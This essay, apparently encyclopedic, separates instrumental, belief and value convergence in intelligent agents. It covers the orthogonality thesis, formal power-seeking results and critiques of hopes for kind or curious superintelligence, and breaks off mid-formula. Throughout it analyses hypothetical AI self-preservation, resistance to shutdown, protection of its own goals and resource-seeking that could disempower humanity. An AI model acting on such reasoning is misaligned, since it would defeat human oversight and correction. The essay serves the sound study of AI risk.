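# Instrumental convergence, belief convergence and value convergence: three claims about intelligent agents that are often confused

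## The three claims and how they come to be confused

Instrumental convergence, belief convergence and value convergence are claims about what intelligent agents have in common. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final aims have reason to seek the same means, such as money, energy or computing power. Belief convergence is the claim that agents come to agree on matters of fact as their evidence and reasoning improve. Value convergence is the claim that agents who start out wanting different things for their own sake come to want the same things as their intelligence or knowledge grows. People have long asked whether learning leads minds to agree. The modern version of the question, which is about machines, owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named instrumental convergence.

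The three claims support very different forecasts about a machine far more intelligent than its makers. If values converge, one could expect it to arrive on its own at the same values as other highly intelligent agents. If only means converge, it would compete with people for land and electricity, whatever its goals. If only beliefs converge, people could learn a great deal of physics from it and still not know how it would treat them.

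### Two makers and a ton of steel

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and what it wants, such as a person, a company, an animal or perhaps a computer program. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, and they come in degrees, from faint suspicion to near certainty. A final value (often called a "final goal") is something the agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it seeks because it helps to achieve a final value. For most people, the company of friends is a final value and getting a train ticket is an instrumental subgoal.

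The paperclip maker, a stock figure in this debate, is an agent that wants only for as many paperclips as possible to exist. A second agent, the vaccine maker, wants as many people as possible to be immune to disease. Both buy computing power, one to schedule its wire-drawing machines and the other to search through protein structures. They also agree on the temperature at which steel melts, how carbon makes it brittle, and which alloys survive repeated steam cleaning. Then a single ton of steel is left on the market. Suppose both agree that it would yield either a million paperclips or one fermentation tank that could produce 200,000 doses of vaccine a year.

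Economists describe what an agent prefers with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The paperclip maker's function assigns a million to the wire and zero to the tank, while the vaccine maker's assigns zero to the wire and 200,000 to the tank. The two functions rank the outcomes in opposite order, and no further fact about steel will reverse either ranking. The two makers are in conflict only because both have a use for the steel.

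### What each claim holds fixed

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most final values. If *s* is a subgoal such as more computing power, then for most final values *v*, in a wide range of situations, an agent is more likely to achieve *v* with *s* than without it: P(*v* | *s*) > P(*v* | not *s*). The final values differ from agent to agent and do not change, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Intelligence matters only for whether an agent acts on the reasons it has, since, as Bostrom adds, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice them. He names several such subgoals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

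Belief convergence and value convergence are both claims about change. In belief convergence, the gap between two agents' degrees of belief in a factual proposition *p*, |P_A(*p* | *E*) − P_B(*p* | *E*)|, shrinks towards zero as the evidence *E* accumulates. The conditions under which this happens are studied in the mathematics of probability. In value convergence, the distance between U_A and U_B, the ways the two agents rank outcomes, shrinks because the agents become more intelligent or knowledgeable.

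*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a looser version of value convergence, in which agents with higher general intelligence have more predictable motivations. Neither version specifies which values agents converge on, so every highly intelligent agent might end up wanting paperclips. Anyone who wants to argue from value convergence to a machine that is good to human beings therefore needs a further claim about what those values are. The essay distinguishes two possibilities. Highly intelligent agents might tend towards behaviour that is friendly to humans, or towards whatever behaviour is morally best, which might not be friendly to humans.

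The two makers show that agents can share subgoals and beliefs without sharing final values. The example is still coherent if both study for a thousand years, since the paperclip maker could become an expert in metallurgy and still have making paperclips as its final goal.

Values can also converge when beliefs do not. Two vaccine makers could have the same final value but no way to exchange data. One has hospital records from the north and expects one strain of influenza next winter, while the other has records from the south and expects another. Because their forecasts differ, they buy different supplies. If every observer saw only its own part of the world, final values might converge everywhere while beliefs continued to differ.

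Agents do not need shared beliefs to have a shared subgoal either. Two prospectors both want a mule, even if one is sure that the gold lies north and the other that it lies south. Agents can also agree on all the facts without having a common subgoal. Bostrom allows that for agents without efficient technology, gathering more resources may use up more than it yields, and that even intelligence can be a waste. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. If such conditions were the rule, well-informed agents with different final values would agree, among other things, that little was worth acquiring.

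Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *possible* final values, which may differ from the values agents actually have. Suppose that all actual agents, as they grew wiser, came to want the bare life of a hermit. Their final values would have converged, and hardly any of them would want more land or computers. Land and computers could still be useful for most possible final values, with the hermits' values among the exceptions.

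### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known argument against the strongest form of value convergence, appears in the same paper that named instrumental convergence. He argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses humans in almost every field, could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

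The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or rationality in the fuller sense in which some philosophers call certain desires irrational. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still plan very well. He treats moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, in much the same way. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully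 grasps them, a system might plan very well but lack the ability to grasp them.

So Bostrom denies that high intelligence alone guarantees any particular final value, such as kindness. He says in a footnote that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. In his conclusion he warns against assuming that a superintelligence will *necessarily* share the values people associate with wisdom, but grants that builders might, with deliberate effort, make one that does.

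The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether high intelligence makes some final values more likely than others. Muggsy Bogues, who was 1.60 metres tall, played fourteen seasons of professional basketball in the United States, so short stature is compatible with a professional career, even though height matters in the game. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and final value might be possible while nearly all the highly intelligent agents that anyone ever builds cluster in one part of the graph. The thesis is therefore compatible with value convergence as a claim about what tends to happen, and contradicts only the claim that values *must* converge.

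Readers often confuse what is possible with what is likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is largely a complaint about this confusion. The essay distinguishes the modest claim that hostile superintelligence is possible, the claim that there is a substantial chance of it, and the claim that intelligence tells one almost nothing about motivation. It argues that people who defend the boldest claim tend to retreat to the modest one when challenged. Its evidence that the confusion is common is weak. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, while in a reworded poll, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility. Whatever the polls show, an outcome is not likely just because it is possible. Some writers argue that because the space of possible motivations is enormous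 and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival, a superintelligence's motivations will almost certainly fall outside that part. That follows only if something like a random draw decides which motivations a machine gets. Engineers try to produce particular motivations, although they may do it badly.

The essay also speculates about how a likely link could arise. Developers mostly want machines that are compatible with people, and they may get them. It might be impossible to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Conscious minds might have a built-in pull towards pleasant experience. If friendly machines are common because developers chose to make them friendly, then the values did not converge because of intelligence, and a developer with other wishes would get another result. The suggestion about social modelling, however, is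 a case of value convergence proper, because acquiring the skill would also mean acquiring the value.

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. He made this engineering forecast in 2012, before anyone had trained large language models on human writing. The orthogonality thesis is not evidence for the forecast, which needs separate support.

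### The hope for a kind superintelligence

In a column for Arab News on 1 October 2026, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh asked whether a superintelligence might turn out to be kind. OpenAI had reported the month before that thousands of coordinated AI agents produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Rafizadeh sees such feats as an early sign of what self-improving systems could achieve. He argues that humans acquired their taste for dominance under scarcity and tribal pressure, and that a machine need not inherit it. In his opinion, the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful. He therefore asks whether it is at least plausible that a far greater intelligence would find cruelty and subjugation self-defeating, and cooperation better.

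He asks this as a question and answers, "We simply do not know". Two weeks earlier, in *AI: Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?*, Rafizadeh had warned that a self-improving system might try to obtain more computing resources, manipulate people or resist being shut down, though he called such scenarios speculative. He argues only that a gentle future is plausible, and his reasons are weaker than they look.

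Rafizadeh's point about evolution is sound, and Bostrom makes it too, but it rules out more than Rafizadeh wants. Social species inherit loyalty to friends and resentment of cheats just as they inherit status-seeking, so a mind without that inheritance starts with none of them. The worry about machines taking resources also doesn't depend on inherited appetites. A paperclip maker with no evolutionary history would still buy computing power, because computing power helps it make paperclips.

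The remark about clever, kind people generalizes from one species to all minds. Even if the pattern is real, it holds among people who also have human brains, had human childhoods, and depend on other people all their lives. To extend it to machines, one has to assume that intelligence itself produces the kindness and would still do so in a mind without those other traits.

Rafizadeh partly protects his argument by saying that he is not using "intelligence" in the usual sense. He associates high intelligence with taking other people's perspective, thinking long-term and disliking unnecessary suffering. If those traits are part of what the word means, the highest intelligence is kind by definition. But then a proof about fluid flow is no sign that such an intelligence is coming, because the proof demonstrates intelligence in the ordinary sense. His argument also needs the premise that machines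 which acquire ordinary intelligence acquire intelligence in his sense too. That premise is value convergence toward kindness, which is what he set out to make plausible.

A superintelligence might discover that domination is inefficient, as Rafizadeh suggests, but this would change its means and not its final goal. A paperclip maker that finds it gets more paperclips by trading with its neighbours than by fighting them will trade, but its only final goal will still be to make paperclips. The cooperation Rafizadeh describes is an instrumental subgoal, but he treats it as a change in the agent's values. Bostrom warns against relying on such cooperation, because an agent that behaves well to serve its final goal will stop when something else serves that goal better. Rafizadeh's argument requires cooperation to remain the most efficient policy even towards those who are too weak to retaliate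 and have little to trade. Cooperation is often the most efficient policy between parties of roughly equal strength, but a superintelligence and a human population would not be roughly equal.

### The truth-seeking AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it curious. In remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk said that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

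Musk gave his full reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Understanding requires a mind that exists and is curious, so he argued that an AI with this mission would want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms. It would also be curious about where humanity is going, so "understanding the universe means you would care about propagating humanity into the future". In his view, wiping people out would gain the AI a minuscule number of extra robots, all alike, and it would lose all the information humans would have gone on producing. He cautioned that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties".

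Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists sought truth rigorously in their own field and discovered new physics, yet one would not want them to become ever more powerful. Musk replied that a scientist who works inside a system he cannot escape need not believe in it, and he cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. That may be true of some of these scientists, but it is not true of all of them. Patel's own example, Werner Heisenberg, is a poor one because historians still argue about his sympathies, but Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi party in 1933. A single such case is enough to show that sharing the physics does not entail sharing the values. The argument from true beliefs to good values needs a further premise, that anyone who knows enough comes to want the right things.

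On a better reading, Musk's plan does not need that premise. He wants to make understanding the universe the AI's final value by design, rather than expecting knowledge to create that value. Care for humanity is then supposed to follow from it. On this reading, the argument can fail in two places.

Musk expects engineers to build truth-seeking into future systems by training them against reality, because nobody can fool physics and a rocket with a design error blows up. Such training rewards accuracy, but accuracy is useful to an agent with almost any final value, so the paperclip maker and the vaccine maker would both do well in the test. The blog post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes being interested in truth because it helps one make useful predictions, which it calls the most common reason, from loving the subject as a child loves dinosaurs. *More on Some of the Plans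 We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI for truth-seeking is not a way to make it robustly care about truth. The supplement cites the episode in which xAI's model Grok, instructed not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, began to call itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence that developers cannot yet predict what an instruction will produce, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would value.

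The other weak point is the inference from curiosity to care. If the training works and the AI values understanding for its own sake, humans matter to it as something to study, so preserving them is an instrumental subgoal. Alexander observes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, and make half of humanity suffer and the other half flourish. It might lose interest in humans once it had learned what it wanted to know, or scan everyone and study the copies. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way of producing truths.

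Musk's point about the extra robots is a partial answer, because if keeping humanity takes almost no resources, even a mild interest may be enough to save it. But this supports only the survival of some humans somewhere, under whatever conditions suit the observer. When Patel remarked that people do not expand the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that people have at least set up protected zones for them. Musk's point also doesn't address Patel's suggestion that the matter people are made of could become something even more interesting. For the inference to hold, keeping humans alive and free would have to be permanently among the best uses a curious mind could find for the planet they live on. Otherwise, the argument needs a different premise, that the AI values people for their own sake.

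Musk himself keeps returning to that alternative. In the same interview he said he would remind Grok that humanity is its "daddy". In August 2026, when the investor Naval Ravikant wrote that one cannot create God and keep him on a leash, Musk answered "I hope AI is nice to us", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'* (2026). In October, talking to his biographer Walter Isaacson, he again named truth and curiosity as the most important principles for a safe AI, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"). By December he had gone further. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of a later conversation under the same title, summarises him as wanting developers to instil the value of freedom in AI directly, perhaps by having it optimise for the greatest overall freedom of action for all human beings. An AI with that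 final value would have a reason to care about people whether or not it found them interesting. But giving it that value means choosing a morality for it, which the appeal to curiosity in 2023 was supposed to avoid.

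## What theory shows about shared subgoals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, which opens with a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

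Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with many other things they want.

### Five subgoals and the reasons for them

The first of the five items on Bostrom's list is self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival.

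Another shared subgoal is goal preservation. An agent that wants paperclips will make more of them next year if it still wants them then, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal. It will still revise its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself and switch bodies, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping any particular body.

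Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning leads to better decisions. In the usual formal models, free information never has negative value, since an agent can ignore it. But in practice, getting and using information takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. What counts as better depends on who is judging. Bostrom notes that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms made cloth more cheaply and made the weavers' skills worthless.

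The last subgoal on the list is acquiring resources, because an agent with advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep using more of them. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check that there really are 32, then check again, without end. This works only if the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing it would rather do, so even a slight preference for leaving things alone would stop the checking.

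All five reasons are informal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that they depend on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he argues against two existing accounts, one of which defines promotion in terms of probability. The reasons also depend on what "most goals" means, which several authors have since tried to define precisely.

### The theorem about open options

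Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building. Each state has a reward, and the rewards represent the agent's final values. The agent follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for moving that earns the greatest total reward when later rewards count for less.

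The theorem relies on a symmetry assumption. Shuffling an assignment of rewards to states gives the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" goals if, for any assignment, it holds for most of the shuffled versions, each counted once. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the result in simplified form. Suppose that two moves lead into separate regions that the agent cannot enter any other way, and that, after some relabelling of states, every path through the first region has a counterpart in the second. Then at least as many shuffled versions favour entering the second region as favour entering the first.

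A small example shows why. Going left leads only to outcome A, while going right leads to a junction that offers B, C or D. Agents care only about the outcome, not the route. Each agent's values for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. An agent goes left only if A is its favourite. Suppose an agent's values are 10, 7, 3 and 1. There are 24 equally likely ways to assign those numbers to the four outcomes. A gets the 10 in 6 of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. The same count holds for any four different numbers, so 3/4 of agents go right. At the junction, a third of those agents choose each of B, C and D.

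Most agents therefore take the same first step, even though they want different outcomes. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, 99 agents in 100 would go right, but any two of those agents would want the same outcome only one time in 99.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which doesn't count because the agent can't affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. If values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

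A machine that has been shut down is like the agent at A, because it can only stay shut down. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, though their theorem does not establish it, that agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

Thorstad makes two objections to the counting. The first is that shuffling an agent's goals reveals little about the actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two options describes a man who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have become that man. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the shuffled versions of him prefer a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. In the four-outcome example, if developers succeed in making every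 agent want A most, no agent goes right. The figure of 3/4 is what to expect if we know nothing about the agents' goals, and anything we know about how they got those goals can change it.

In his second objection, Thorstad imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of rooms that a machine can never leave and where it can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the four-outcome example, they might add eleven such rooms beside A. Then 12 of the 15 outcomes lie to the left, and 4/5 of agents go left. Either AI safety has a remarkably easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the rooms are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but he points out that accepting it means abandoning the kind of counting that produced the original result.

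The second answer seems right, but it still allows a more modest argument. A running machine can bring about outcomes that differ in ways that matter to agents with many different goals, while the sheep rooms hardly differ. That is plausible, but it is a premise about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than another to please her, and learning how much she likes one outcome gives no information about how much she likes the others. Gallow proves that, for any two courses of action in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

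Gallow still finds three biases. First, Sia somewhat favours actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling, while an action with one sure result is more often the best available (and more often the worst). Second, she favours keeping her desires. Third, she favours choices that lead to more choices, for the same reason that most agents go right in the four-outcome example. In Gallow's example, Sia can take each day's prize or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

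Gallow denies that these biases would lead Sia to pursue the goals on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so the bias towards further choices makes her more likely to choose roulette. The results of acquiring new technology or a better mind are also hard to foresee, so her bias against chance, if it has any effect here, makes her less likely to pursue either.

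In the discussion under Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter objected that where technology and resources give an agent more control later, most agents with random goals would acquire them early. Gallow answered that an early step towards power does open up more plans, but that those plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that even odds between whole plans do not imply even odds between first steps. The four-outcome example supports this, since the agent can either go left or go right and then take B, C or D. The odds between any two of these four plans are even, but three of the four begin by going right.

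In the same reply, the commenter proposed a version without chance, in which the agent knows exactly what each action will do and has the same number of actions at every step. It can make small edits to the world, or spend one step on "improve technology", which makes each later edit ten times larger. The commenter expected nearly all the best plans to include the improvement. Whether they do depends on what "random" means. If every complete history of the world gets its own independent value, each first step leads to equally many histories, so the improvement gives no advantage. If similar histories get similar values, an agent limited to small edits can reach only outcomes it likes about equally, so larger edits are worth having. Familiar goals fit the second case, since anyone who likes a house at 21 degrees likes it nearly as much at 21.1. But relying on that already assumes something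 about the goals agents will have, and Gallow thinks such questions call for careful empirical work.

Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", because for most items on the list there are decisions in which a randomly motivated Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. But Bostrom claimed only that the subgoals help in a wide range of situations, which can be true despite some counterexamples. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, so he cannot show that the counterexamples are typical. His results are better evidence that nobody can prove the thesis by assuming only that desires are random than that the thesis is false.

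### Tarsney's partial vindication

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he calls the kernel of truth in the idea. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent that can bring about A, B, or any lottery between the two has more power than one that can only bring about a coin toss between them.

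Tarsney's random agents are less peculiar than Sia. No outcome is favoured in advance, every pattern of values is possible, and the agents almost certainly care about something, but the values of different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the richer position. If the richer position extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent almost surely chooses it and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

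Survival and information fit this pattern with some idealisation. An agent that survives can choose not to act, which leads to roughly the same outcome as its destruction would have. An agent that gains information can ignore it. In practice, nearly every choice rules out some options, so the options left by one choice seldom include all those left by another.

Many positions cannot be ranked. Suppose that in the first position an agent may eliminate one of four outcomes, A, B, C and D, which leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second it may raise one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a value of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, expects 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a value of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other three, expects 1/3 in the first and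 1/2 in the second. So the position most agents choose depends on how many are hard to please. Tarsney generalises this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what his random agents will do.

The difficulty matters less when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can bring about its favourite outcome, whatever that is. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about a machine with a good chance of gaining such power than about machines in a world with many other agents. Pursuing power in that world is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

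### From useful to catastrophic

Much of this disagreement is about which claim the arguments are supposed to establish. Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that certain things would be useful for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, which is the one that matters for human survival, is that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

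Bostrom defines convergent instrumental values as those that are useful for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad and Gallow both reject this inference. Gallow says he could do a lot with a billion dollars but won't try to earn it, because he values his time more. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

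Even a modest penalty for going right can deter many agents from seeking a position that would be useful to them. Suppose the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going right subtracts a penalty *c* from the value an agent receives. The share of agents who still go right is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4, which is almost exactly half when *c* is 0.25 and about 27 per cent when *c* is 0.5. Three-quarters of agents would still be better off if they were placed at the junction without the penalty.

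One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Bostrom imagines self-replicating probes that settle other star systems using little more of the agent's resources than the first launch requires, so even small gains would justify launching one. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few drawbacks is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is right about drawbacks such as breaking a promise, which matter only to an agent that cares about promises. It is less convincing about wasted time, wasted energy and failed attempts, which set back an agent with almost any goal and which greater skill would reduce.

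Defenders can also reply that the bank example works only because Thorstad has scruples, and that we can't assume a machine would have them. Thorstad answers that language models understand morality well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act during a long task in which nobody asks it such a question.

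Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne support Thorstad on the last step. They observe that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because conquest is also expensive and dangerous for states, while only goodwill would restrain an agent that could disempower everyone at little risk. Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact odds matter less. That is a good reason for caution, but his odds apply to agents with random goals, and he does not claim that real agents will have such goals.

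Even if the catastrophic version of the thesis were true, agents' final values would be as diverse as before. Thorstad notes that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is equally compatible with an agent that wants power in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

### Goals that protect themselves

One item on Bostrom's list, preserving one's final values, counts directly against value convergence. If agents with different final values all have reason to preserve them, this shared subgoal helps keep their values different. Suppose the paperclip maker foresees that a course in moral philosophy would turn it into a vaccine maker. It would then make far fewer paperclips, so its current values give it a reason to skip the course.

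This is also the item that holds up best in Gallow's analysis. In his simplest case, Sia either keeps her desires and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopts new desires that will make her choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change. She therefore compares the world in which she changes and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds in which she keeps her desires. If her values for these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability two-thirds.

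Some agents, however, have reason to let their goals change. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, where the left button makes it want to push the right one and the right button makes it want to push the left. The quickest way to serve its present goal is to let that goal change. Bostrom mentions agents that want to acquire certain values, such as compassion, and agents that discard part of a goal because it isn't worth the storage it uses. People who decide to have a child often expect to gain a new final value.

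Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue more generally that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it still has. A defender of goal preservation can reply that the paperclip maker decides before its goal changes. When it considers whether to let engineers rewrite it tomorrow, it still wants paperclips and can foresee that the rewrite will lead to fewer of them.

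James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström describe an exception that could lead to value convergence. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), they argue that a machine might change its own final values to become better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. The paperclip maker may find that nobody will sell it steel on credit, because everyone knows it will default as soon as defaulting yields more paperclips. If others can inspect its goals, it can solve this problem by rewriting itself to value keeping promises for their own sake. Acting honest would not be enough, because others would see its real goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that under fierce competition many machines might make similar changes and end up with nearly the same utility function.

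That would be value convergence in the full sense, produced by instrumental reasoning. It requires that others can at least partly observe an agent's goals, and that their reactions matter to the agent. A single superintelligence without rivals would have nobody to reassure. The shared values also wouldn't have to be kind, since a reputation for carrying out threats can be as useful in bargaining as a reputation for honesty. The paper says that nothing in its analysis weakens the case that such machines would be dangerous.

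### Rivals for the same means

The paperclip maker and the vaccine maker compete for the ton of steel because only one of them can melt it down. Agents don't have to compete for every resource they both use, though. Either maker can copy the other's metallurgical data and leave the original intact.

Power in Tarsney's sense is not always scarce either. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to disempower the others. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent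 subgoal in its own right.

Agreement on final values can remove the conflict. Two vaccine makers who care only about how many people are immune have no reason to fight over the steel, since each is content to let the more efficient one use it. This depends on their wanting the same state of the world, rather than each wanting the steel or the credit for themselves. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant joked about the harmony between two kings who each wanted Milan for himself, quoting a pledge attributed to Francis I of France that he wanted to have whatever his brother Charles wanted to have.

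## Whether shared subgoals are evidence of shared final values

Two kings who both raise armies may want the same city or different ones, and someone who sees only the armies can't tell which. People still conclude, in two ways, that agents who share means also share ends or will come to share them. Some treat similar behaviour as a sign of similar values, reasoning that if every advanced machine gathers computing power, the machines must want much the same thing. Others accept that agents start with different values, but predict that they will all come to want a shared means for its own sake.

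### What gathering resources reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be applied to the inference from behaviour. Suppose an observer wants to know whether two agents have the same final values, and sees both of them gather resources. In terms of odds, the rule is

P(same | both gather) / P(different | both gather) = [P(both gather | same) / P(both gather | different)] × [P(same) / P(different)]

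The factor in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the agents' values are the same than if they differ. A ratio of 1 does not change the observer's opinion.

Take some illustrative numbers. The observer starts with a probability of 10 per cent that the values are the same. Two agents with the same values both gather resources with probability 0.90, and two agents with different values do so with probability 0.85, because resources are useful for most goals. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the new probability is

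(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

So the observation raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. If the observer had found that at least one agent gathered nothing, the probability would have fallen only to about 7 per cent.

The figure of 0.85 is high because of instrumental convergence. The more widely that thesis holds, the closer the figure comes to 0.90 and the less the observer learns. Anyone who believes that nearly all agents will seek resources therefore has a reason not to infer shared values from resource-seeking. It would take 39 independent observations of this strength to raise the probability of shared values above one half, and repeated observations would rarely be independent, since an agent that buys computers in March will probably buy more in April whatever it wants them for.

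In the four-outcome example, going left leads only to A, and going right leads to a choice of B, C or D. Before an agent moves, each outcome has a 1/4 probability of being its favourite. Going right rules out A and raises the probability of B, C and D to 1/3 each, because an agent that preferred any of them would have made the same move. If a second agent also goes right, the probability that the two have the same favourite rises from 1/4 to 1/3. With 99 outcomes to the right instead of three, it rises from 1/100 to 1/99.

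### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets rewards and works out how to behave. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to work out the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that fit a given policy. If *R* assigns one reward to each state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

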